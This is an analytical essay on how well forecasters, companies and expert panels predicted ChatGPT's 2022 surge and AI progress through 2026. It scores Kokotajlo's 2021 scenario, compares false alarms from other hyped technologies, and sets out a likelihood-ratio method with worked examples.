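Named staff have described similar expectations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). John Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to reach the mainstream. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought that people who work on the models all day forget how surprising they are to others. Altman was more optimistic on launch day, writing that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think", but he gave no number or date.

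Two managers added detail on the company's podcast, released in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). On the night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found about five of the answers acceptable. The staff were still debating whether to go ahead. Mark Chen, now the chief research officer, explained their doubts much as Agarwal had, saying that people inside the company quickly get used to what a model can do. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled wondering on the first day whether the dashboard was broken. On the second day he attributed the traffic to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he expected it to drop. According to the podcast's host, Altman told staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would fade.

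These accounts call for some caution, because a company benefits from describing its success as accidental. But hindsight usually makes people remember that they knew all along, and the company's lack of preparation is consistent with the accounts. Turley said that it ran out of chips and database connections and that nothing was set up to run a product. A company that expected tens of millions of users would have bought capacity in advance.

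The staff had reason for their expectations. Developers had been able to use similar models for most of a year without producing a mass-market chatbot. That was better evidence than most outsiders had, but it was misleading. Knowing the model helped with predicting capability, as it had for the forecaster who learned GPT-4's exam score early, but it gave the staff no similar advantage in predicting uptake.

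### A scenario from August 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the best-known forecast to get chatbots roughly right. *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT launched, is an invented history of the next five years. He wrote a plausible account of 2022, then a plausible account of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on. He expected reality to depart from the scenario quickly.

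For 2022 he imagined that companies would tune large models to answer questions or hold conversations. These chatbots would be "fun to talk to but erratic and ultimately considered shallow by intellectuals". They would have few important uses, but people would pay for them because they were fun. For 2023 he wrote that "the hype is insane now", with everyone discussing whether the models had common sense and expecting AI assistants and companions any day.

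Even the forecaster who took chatbots most seriously had written his scenario without looking up how many people used them. The day after posting it, he added a note saying he had just learned that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and a $420 million annual market, and that one article expected the global market to grow by about 30% a year. He predicted faster growth. A later edit pointed readers to XiaoIce, whose makers claimed fifteen times as many users in China as he had found.

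The table scores the scenario's main claims in order.

| Year | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune models to answer questions and chat | InstructGPT in January, ChatGPT in November | Right |
| 2022 | Leading models also handle images, video and perhaps audio | GPT-3.5 handled only text; OpenAI announced image input with GPT-4 in 2023 | Too early |
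| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but have few important uses | True of Replika, but people soon used ChatGPT for work and school | Half right |
| 2022 | Programmers build the first libraries for chaining prompts, and shopping assistants remain a dream | LangChain, one such library, appeared in October 2022 | Right |
| 2023 | Training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million | About right |
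| 2023 | Venture money floods in, though most new apps don't work | Generative AI funding rose nearly ninefold | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within a year or so | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion | Right |
| 2024 | Growth in chatbot users slows and hype begins to fade | ChatGPT's weekly users tripled to 300 million in the thirteen months to December 2024 | Wrong |
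| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | The US imposed the main controls in October 2022 | Right, but two years late |
| 2024 | AI propaganda spreads widely | Little sign of it on the scale he described | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Meta's Cicero did well against people in November 2022 | Three years late |
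| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models run longer | OpenAI released its first such "reasoning" model in September 2024 | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users | Too low |

Kokotajlo's wrong forecast for 2024 matters most here because it concerned uptake. In his scenario, chatbots appealed to a particular kind of person, and "that userbase is mostly captured already and so the growth rate has slowed". He expected a stereotype to develop of a lonely man whose only friend was a program. That describes Replika's market fairly well. The forecast would also have looked good in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT's traffic fell.

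He did very well on capability and came close on timing, but he underestimated uptake. He gave no user numbers for 2022 or 2023 and put hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, about two years late. The scenario also has no single free product that brings in the public.

Kokotajlo was losing confidence in his forecast just before it came true. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, when he was working at OpenAI, he wrote that he had felt "mildly bad about my chatbot-centered narrative, as of a month ago", but that ChatGPT's reception had put things "basically on trend".

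### How people remember it

Later accounts overstate the scenario's accuracy. Scott Alexander, who helped Kokotajlo write a sequel, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "he got it all right", then listed a few errors, on chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. He left out the 2024 slowdown. To show how hard the prediction had been, he also wrote that in 2021 only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, which overlooks the millions who used XiaoIce and Replika.

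In 2026 Kokotajlo went through the scenario with the magazine editor Clara Collier, but the interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), doesn't mention the slowdown either. Much of what he recalled matches the original, including the hundreds of millions of chatbot users, the models writing "notes to self" and the claim that AI would not yet have sped up economic growth. He readily admitted the errors on propaganda and chip factories.

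Some of his recollections make the forecast sound closer to what happened than it was. He told Collier that he had predicted good agents for 2025 that could use a computer, browse the internet alone and run for long periods. The 2025 chapter describes models that run longer, play Diplomacy and get better at tasks, but it includes no browsing or computer use. An assistant that shops online appears in the 2022 chapter as something people dream about, and working assistants arrive in 2026. He also linked the phrase "trillions of parameters" to his 2023 forecast, but the text gives about half a trillion for that year and reaches trillions only in 2025. These are small slips that anyone might make about a five-year-old document.

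Selection bias is a bigger worry than faulty memory. Few people wrote year-by-year scenarios in 2021, and Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a better one with as much detail. That is a fair defense of his skill, but it wouldn't have helped someone in 2022 decide which of the many confident writers about the future deserved attention.

### A consultancy grades itself

Before ChatGPT came out, the American research and advisory firm Forrester forecast in its annual autumn predictions that 10% of Fortune 500 companies would generate content with AI tools in 2023. A year later, Forrester's *Were Our Predictions For 2023 Correct?* (2023) counted this as a hit and added, "We blew this one out of the water."

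Forrester's prediction was right about the direction and probably about the number. But Forrester assessed its own prediction, using evidence that does not match it. In its survey, 52% of enterprises had a company-wide strategy for generative AI. Of those, 29% were experimenting and about a third planned to expand, or roughly 15% and 17% of all the enterprises surveyed. The survey covered enterprises in general, not the Fortune 500, and having a strategy is different from producing content. The 10% mark may also have been easy to reach, since marketing departments were already buying tools such as Jasper's in 2022.

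Forrester used the same event to excuse its failed prediction that larger companies would buy a third of the specialist suppliers of customer-service technology. It said generative AI had changed the buyers' priorities. An analyst who had foreseen the surge would have got both predictions right. Forrester had foreseen only a modest rise in one corporate use of AI, and ChatGPT pushed the actual rise far higher.

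### Could anyone have known the date?

OpenAI itself did not know the launch date until shortly before. According to the Forbes account, the company decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot in favor of more specialized products, then reversed course in November after those failed to catch on internally and tools such as Stable Diffusion had become popular. On the podcast, Turley recalled that the project had not started some weeks before the launch. Image generators were therefore a leading indicator partly because they helped to cause the release. However, an outsider with access to every OpenAI meeting in September would have learned that the company did not plan to launch a chatbot.

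Even knowing the right date would not have shown how the public would respond. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, then at Columbia University, tested how predictable hits are. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download for free. One group, chosen at random, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

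The same 48 songs and similar listeners produced eight different charts. In the worlds where people could see download counts, popular songs became more popular than in the independent group, and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among the listeners who chose independently, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent top five had about an even chance of reaching the top five in a given world. When the researchers sorted the list by downloads, which made popularity more visible, both effects grew.

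A simple model shows why. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many thousands of listeners, each song's share settles, but it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100%. The first few choices, which are luck, largely determine the result. Something similar could have happened with ChatGPT, since people learned about it from each other. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the first days. On this view, if history ran eight times, Character.AI might be the famous chatbot in one run, and in another the public might show as little interest in ChatGPT as it had in BlenderBot.

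But the experiment measured competition between songs, while a forecaster of the surge needed to know whether people would use any chatbot at all. Quality also mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Salganik and Watts later showed some listeners a reversed ranking as if it were real, and the very best songs still recovered in the long run, though people downloaded fewer songs overall. Chatbots in 2022 differed in quality more than the 48 amateur songs did, and ChatGPT was better at ordinary requests than BlenderBot 3 or Galactica. ChatGPT also kept growing for years after the novelty had passed, which is hard to attribute to a lucky start.

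The case that some large surge was likely is therefore fairly strong. Once a capable model was free and easy to use, companies would keep launching chatbots until one caught on. Google and Anthropic both had unreleased ones by the autumn. As an invented example, suppose each launch has a 20% chance of starting a surge, and five companies launch within a year. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one surge is:

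1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Any single launch is unlikely to set off a surge, but a surge at some point in the year is likely. The launches are not independent, though, because they all depend on whether the public wants a chatbot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it doesn't, in which case every launch fails, and that otherwise each launch has a 40% chance of success. A single launch still has a 20% chance, but the chance of a surge within five launches drops to 46%.

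This second version may also explain why well-informed people expected so little on 29 November. BlenderBot 3, Character.AI and Galactica had all opened to the public since August without starting a surge. If all three were fair trials, the probability that the public wanted a chatbot falls from 50% to about 18%, and the chance that the next launch succeeds falls from 20% to about 7%. They were probably not fair trials, since Galactica was for scientists, BlenderBot 3 was a weaker product, and Character.AI was still new and built for role-play. Deciding how far to discount them meant judging what ordinary people would find useful, and nobody had good data on that before ChatGPT.

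## The same indicators on other technologies and on AI since 2023

AI's record is too short to show how often these indicators give false alarms. Other technologies provide more evidence, because investors, executives and analysts were just as confident about several products that the public hardly used. The years since 2023 provide a separate test. By then forecasters knew how quickly people could take up a chatbot, and many made numerical predictions.

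### Four booms without a surge

Comparing ChatGPT only with technologies that failed would turn up false alarms everywhere, so the cases need a selection rule that ignores the outcome. One such rule is to include any technology that a research firm predicted, between 2015 and 2022, would be in widespread use by 2026 or earlier. Messaging bots, self-driving cars, crypto assets and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset or screen) are a sample of the technologies that qualify. Because the rule requires a forecast, analysts' forecasts gave a signal in every case, so these cases can test only funding and company surveys.

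The bots were the closest in kind to ChatGPT. In April 2016 Facebook let outside developers put automated chat programs on Messenger, and within a year they had built about 100,000. Gartner, an American research firm, predicted that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. Oracle, the software company, surveyed 800 senior marketing and sales managers that year, and 80% said they already used chatbots or planned to by 2020. But the bots couldn't follow ordinary requests. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early 2017 that Facebook's could deal with only about 30% of them without human help. The forecasters had more or less the right product, six years before it worked. (Funding for bots is hard to separate from funding for other AI, so it drops out of the test.)

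In a 2015 World Economic Forum survey of more than 800 executives and experts, 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads by 2025. Business Insider's research arm forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in the field between 2014 and 2017. Yet at the end of 2024 self-driving cars provided only 0.27% of American rideshare trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

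Even a technical measure gave a false alarm for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report how often a human has to take over. Waymo, Google's sister company, cut its rate from 0.8 times per thousand miles to 0.2 between its 2015 and 2016 reports. This fourfold improvement in a year resembled Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark, and it was just as little help in predicting when the public would use the technology. The signal may turn out to have been early rather than false. The median expert on the institute's panel expects 20% of rideshare trips to be driverless by the end of 2030, which would require roughly one doubling a year for six years.

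Crypto is the hardest of the four to judge. CB Insights reported that funding for companies working on blockchains, the shared ledgers on which most crypto assets run, rose from $3.1 billion in 2020 to $25.2 billion in 2021. In a Deloitte survey that year, about three quarters of executives expected digital assets to rival or replace ordinary money within ten years. Gartner's 2019 forecast that blockchains would track $2 trillion of goods and services a year by 2023 plainly failed. On 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT came out, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced that they would close TradeLens, the best-known project for tracking goods on a blockchain.

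As an asset, though, crypto did spread. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 16% of American adults had invested in, traded or used it, slightly more than the 14% who had tried ChatGPT by March 2023. A forecaster who defined a surge as one in seven adults having tried a technology would have to count crypto as a hit. But Pew's figure for crypto was still 17% in 2024, while its figure for ChatGPT reached 34% in 2025.

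In 2022, forecasts, investment and executive surveys all pointed to rapid growth in the metaverse. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and the following February Gartner forecast that a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. McKinsey counted more than $120 billion of investment in the first five months of 2022, against $57 billion in the whole of 2021, and reported that 95% of business leaders expected the metaverse to benefit their industry within a decade. More than half of the $120 billion was Microsoft's planned purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard, but the monthly rate of the remaining investment was still about twice that of 2021. In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users.

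Executive surveys therefore gave false alarms in all four cases if crypto counts as a failure, and in three if it doesn't. Funding gave false alarms in up to three of three cases, though Brookings gives only a total for self-driving cars, and a precise rule needs yearly figures. Earlier, the rule that a doubling of AI investment predicts a surge the next year had one false alarm in seven years without a surge. Adding crypto and the metaverse makes it three in nine. With Laplace's correction, the false alarm rate rises from 2/9 to 4/11 and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.8. This is a little unfair to the rule, since it adds the boom years of other technologies but not their dull ones. The four cases also can't show how often an indicator misses a success, because the selection rule excludes technologies that nobody forecast.

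### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand a year later. The questions covered five benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and public concern. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization. The last column shows how much of the actual rise the median forecaster expected.

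| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
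| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

The benchmark forecasts were far better than in 2021, when the Hypermind contestants predicted about 13% of the first year's rise on MATH. Some were too high and others too low. People who explained their low Cybench forecasts often had not extended the existing trend, or thought that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

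The FrontierMath result makes the crowd look somewhat more accurate than it was. In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored around 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. Much of the combined figure's accuracy comes from averaging the low forecasts made before the announcement with the high ones made after it.

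AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters through posts on X and a newsletter. Of those with professional or academic experience in AI, 80% had five years of it or less. Half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had put it at 2047. Even these very bullish forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half.

Part of that miss came from old data. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the $4.7 billion starting point used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, and that factor splits neatly in two:

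30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.40) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The first factor is the stale baseline, and the second is underestimated growth. Revenue rose 4.75-fold in the year, while the median forecast implied a 3.4-fold rise. About half the error therefore came from the outdated baseline, even though the forecasters could have used a newer figure. This looks like a case of anchoring, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

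The participants' 80% intervals were also less reliable for revenue than for benchmarks. About 80% of these intervals should have contained the true value. Between 70% and 87% did on each benchmark, but only 58% did on revenue. By contrast, participants overestimated public concern. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

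Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specializes in AI forecasting, came third out of the 421. She reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence and found the same pattern, but more pronounced. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where she had answered a week before the o3 announcement. She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. At first she thought this error came from misreading the question as one about total revenue for 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she remembered that she had multiplied the baseline by a growth rate, so the misreading hadn't affected her answer.

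Her forecasts for 2026 raised the revenue figure to $110 billion for the same three companies, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She also named five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, at about 80% confidence each. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI systems were writing such papers well before the deadline.

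### The expert panel

AI Digest's forecasters volunteered, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute invited the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people in policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the industry members work for one of the five leading AI companies. The institute writes the questions, which cover the use of AI as well as its capabilities.

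Few of the panel's forecasts have reached their target dates, but several have already failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecasts from late 2025 for scores on hard programming problems. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the figures for task length. The forecast for working hours comes from Manifold's prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*. Several of the outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel.

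| Question | Panel's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% by the end of 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours a human expert would need | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Mostly below 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
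| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Apparently in September 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025 | 5.7% |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. About a year earlier, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had asked 277 experts how likely such a result was. The most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Todd, who was above average on most questions, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers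 gave a median date of about 2054 for a comparable result.

Some of these misses look larger than they are because the tests are small. The hard programming set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, but together had solved three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already solve. This is a fair point, but the forecast was still wrong, because it didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

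A more general problem is that a forecast with a distant date can be shown to be too low before that date, but not too high. If experts forecast a score of 33% by 2030, a score of 33% in 2025 shows that they were too slow, but a score of 10% in 2027 doesn't yet show that they were too fast. Any scoring done before the dates arrive will therefore find mostly underestimates. In the table, only the forecast for working hours had reached its date, and it was also too low. The panel's forecast that 20% of rideshare trips will be driverless by 2030 could turn out to be far too high, but scoring would not show this for years.

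A milestone can also arrive and mean less than its wording suggested. ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, compares them with a score that superforecasters set in 2024. Early in 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat that score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Within months the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several systems were about level with it (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had already reported that many who expected an early date thought beating the score wouldn't mean much, because the human score is fixed, many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, and AI systems get repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but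 the objections came from panel members' written reasons.

Panelists who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 rated AI's expected impact by 2040 higher the second time, and superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than experts do. For example, they expect AI that can reliably complete an eight-hour software task by 2028, while experts expect it by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts on every AI benchmark.

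### Scoring the groups, and the company leaders

Todd's review, published on 24 October 2026, covers eighteen months of forecasts by different groups. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb was that whatever they said would happen in six months would happen in six to eighteen.

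He traced his early errors to two causes. In early 2025, when AI progress had recently sped up, he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought in percentage points rather than multiples. A benchmark score that grows by a constant factor takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points a year will be far too low within a few years.

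Company leaders' record at predicting AI depends heavily on who picks the predictions and how strictly the deadlines are applied. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had graded by September, the only one that had come true was the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce.

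These two records conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger marks a forecast wrong if it misses its date, while Todd asks how late it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false. An AI seems to have solved one about nine months after the deadline. The prediction was useless to someone who had to act in 2025, but if the solution holds up, McLau's date was much closer than the researchers' 2054.

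Still, the leaders' recent accuracy does not carry over to other technologies. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected most of its rides to be in self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both forecasts would have been wrong even with six to eighteen months added.

One group of outsiders overestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, the sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. But *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and according to Todd, Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion.

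### Are users and revenue harder to predict than test scores?

AI Digest's readers, Cotra, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who are among the people who follow AI most closely, were close to the mark or too high on most capability measures, but all of them were far too low on revenue. The revenue misses are not independent evidence, because they concern the same few companies in the same two years. One unexpected run of growth produced all of them, much as one surge produced every miss in 2022. AI Digest's survey had five questions about benchmarks and only one about revenue, which is too few to show that revenue is harder to forecast in general.

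The expert panel, by contrast, forecast revenue better than benchmark scores. Its superforecasters' revenue forecast for the end of 2026 had failed by July but was roughly the right size, while the FrontierMath forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. One reason may be that test scores have a ceiling and revenue doesn't. Once models begin to do well on a benchmark, they can pass through most of the scale in a year, and a panel that expects steady gains will miss the rise.

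Data on use are scarcer and mixed. OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had hoped, in the same months that nearly everyone's revenue forecasts proved too low. Revenue can grow faster than the number of users if each user pays more, and companies pay for AI according to how much they use. A forecaster could therefore have predicted OpenAI's users perfectly and still been badly wrong about its income.

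The panel's forecast of working hours is the cleanest test of use so far. The outcome comes from the quarterly survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, describe. Generative AI assisted about 4.1% of working hours in November 2024, when ChatGPT was two years old. The median expert's forecast for 2025 was 4%, in other words no growth at all, and the result was 5.7%. For 2027 the median expert expects 8%, and Todd expects 12%. If the share kept growing at the rate of that one year, it would reach:

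5.7% × (5.7 ÷ 4.1)² ≈ 11%

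## How to weight the signals in a new forecast

A forecaster needs to know how each of these indicators did in 2022 before using them again. The table gives each indicator's last reading before the cut-off date, the part of the surge it related to, its lead time and its false alarms. A quiet year is one that was not followed by a surge.

| Indicator | Reading on 29 November 2022 | Bore on | Lead time | False alarms |
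|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pointed the wrong way** | | | | |
| AI venture funding | On course to fall by about a third | Uptake, indirectly | None | 3 in 9 quiet years, counting crypto and the metaverse |
| New AI unicorns | 2 in the third quarter, 14 in the first | Uptake, indirectly | None | Unknown |
| Nvidia's data center sales | Up 1% on the previous quarter | Uptake, indirectly | None, lagged by six months | Unknown |
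| Survey of AI researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059 | Capability | None | Unknown |
| Hypermind contest | 72.5% on MMLU by June 2023, a score Google had already beaten | Capability | None | Unknown |
| Free chatbots of 2022 | Few people used them | Uptake | None | Unknown |
| OpenAI staff's guesses (private) | At most 100,000 users in the first week | Uptake | None | Unknown |
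| **Pointed the right way, but most forecasters discounted it** | | | | |
| Benchmark scores | MMLU 75.2%, MATH 50.3% | Capability | 5 months | 2 in 3 quiet years |
| Training compute | Still doubling about every ten months | Capability | 7 months | Every quiet year |
| Raters' preference for tuned models | 85% chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 | Capability | 8 months | Unknown |
| Metaculus date for general AI | Earlier than 2033, after a sharp fall in April | Capability | 7 months | 1 in 2 quiet years |
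| Use of generative AI products | DALL-E 2 at 3 million users, doubling in five weeks | Uptake | 4 weeks | 4 in 7 quiet years |
| Specialist investors | Sequoia's essay, two October funding rounds | Capability, timing | 10 weeks | Several, including crypto |
| Kokotajlo's scenario | Popular chatbots in 2022, "insane" hype in 2023 | All three | 15 months | Unknown |
| **Never addressed the question** | | | | |
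| McKinsey's adoption survey | 56% of organizations (2021) | Company use | None | 2 in 3 quiet years |
| Official business surveys | 8% of EU firms (2021) | Company use | None | Unknown |

The indicators that pointed the wrong way did the most harm, because anyone who trusted them would have lowered a forecast that was already too low. Company surveys gave no reason to change the forecast. Most of the useful signals were about what the models could do. The only hard figures on uptake that pointed the right way came from DALL-E 2, four weeks before ChatGPT launched.

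### Fix the outcome, then sort the signals

A forecast needs a quantity, a threshold, a date and a named source for the result. For example, a forecast could ask whether a new kind of AI product with fewer than a million weekly users today will have 100 million a year from now, by its maker's own count. ChatGPT would have reached that threshold at least 24 days before the deadline. The wording matters more now because OpenAI can put a new feature in front of 1.2 billion people in a week, so the question has to specify whether a feature inside ChatGPT counts as a product.

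The next step is to sort the signals by what they measure:

- Capability: benchmarks, training compute and blind preference votes.
- Money: funding rounds, valuations and chip sales.
- Use: active users, web traffic and polls of individuals.
- Opinion: expert surveys, tournaments and crowd forecasts.

Sorting the signals shows how much each one can change the forecast. A capability signal, for instance, can only remove doubt about capability. If a forecaster is already 80% sure of the capability, the signal can raise the overall probability by a factor of at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

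### Put a ratio on each signal

Six of the indicators have records just long enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a signal multiplies the odds. The first column of ratios uses the same false alarms but leaves out the 2022 hit, since nobody could have counted it before the launch.

| Signal | Ratio without the 2022 hit | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment at least doubles in a year | 1.4 | 1.8 |
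| Crowd's date for general AI falls by ten years or more | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| A chatbot or generative AI product doubles its users | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Company adoption rises | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Models reach the human range on a recent language test | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Training compute at least doubles | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These ratios are low. Even if all six signals were on today and independent of each other, they would multiply the odds by about 3.6 and raise a 5% forecast to 16%. Without the 2022 hit, the same six would have slightly lowered the odds. The record available in November 2022 therefore gave a careful forecaster no reason to expect a surge. Anyone who did expect one, such as Kokotajlo, was relying on an argument about the product.

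A higher likelihood ratio requires a stricter signal. If a rule had caught the one known surge and given no false alarms in seven quiet years, Laplace's correction would put its hit rate at 2/3 and its false alarm rate at 1/9, for a ratio of 6. A rule based on usage might reach that ratio if it counted only products that are open to anyone without a waitlist, whose weekly users double within a month, and whose use per person does not fall. DALL-E 2 would have failed the first condition until it dropped its waitlist in late September 2022. But a rule this strict can give a signal only once people are already using the product, so the added accuracy comes with less lead time.

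The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the strict rule stays off, the forecaster should multiply the odds by the share of surges it misses divided by the share of quiet years in which it is correctly silent:

(1/3) ÷ (8/9) = 0.375

That lowers a 5% forecast to about 2%. Forecasters who update only when something happens will drift too high.

### A worked forecast

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The forecaster starts at 5% on the question about 100 million weekly users, then sees two signals: a strict use signal with a ratio of 6 and a jump in benchmark scores with a ratio of 2. The ratios apply to odds, so the first step is to convert the probability:

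Start: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

After the use signal: 0.053 × 6 = 0.316, and 0.316 ÷ 1.316 = 24%

After the benchmark jump, if independent: 0.316 × 2 = 0.632, and 0.632 ÷ 1.632 = 39%

The two signals are probably not independent. People may be flocking to the product because the model behind it has improved, in which case the growth in users already reflects some of what the benchmark measures. Suppose it reflects half. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds once, and half of that information is half a doubling, which is the square root of 2:

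0.316 × 2^0.5 = 0.447, and 0.447 ÷ 1.447 = 31%

A forecaster can raise each ratio to the power w, where w is the share of its information that is new. No data set is large enough to measure w for a surge, so the forecaster has to judge it. A poor judgment can cause only a limited error, because the forecast here must fall between 24% (w = 0) and 39% (w = 1).

The forecaster can check these figures against the ceiling on capability signals. If they were 80% sure of the capability after seeing the use signal, certainty would raise the 24% forecast only to 30%. The discounted answer of 31% is therefore slightly too high, and 39% is impossible. A forecaster who gets a figure above 30% either gave the benchmark too large a ratio or was less sure of the capability than they thought.

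### The starting figure matters more

The same two signals lead to very different answers from different starting points:

| Starting figure | After the use signal | With the benchmark discounted | With the benchmark at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 2% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 5% | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| 10% | 40% | 49% | 57% |
| 20% | 60% | 68% | 75% |

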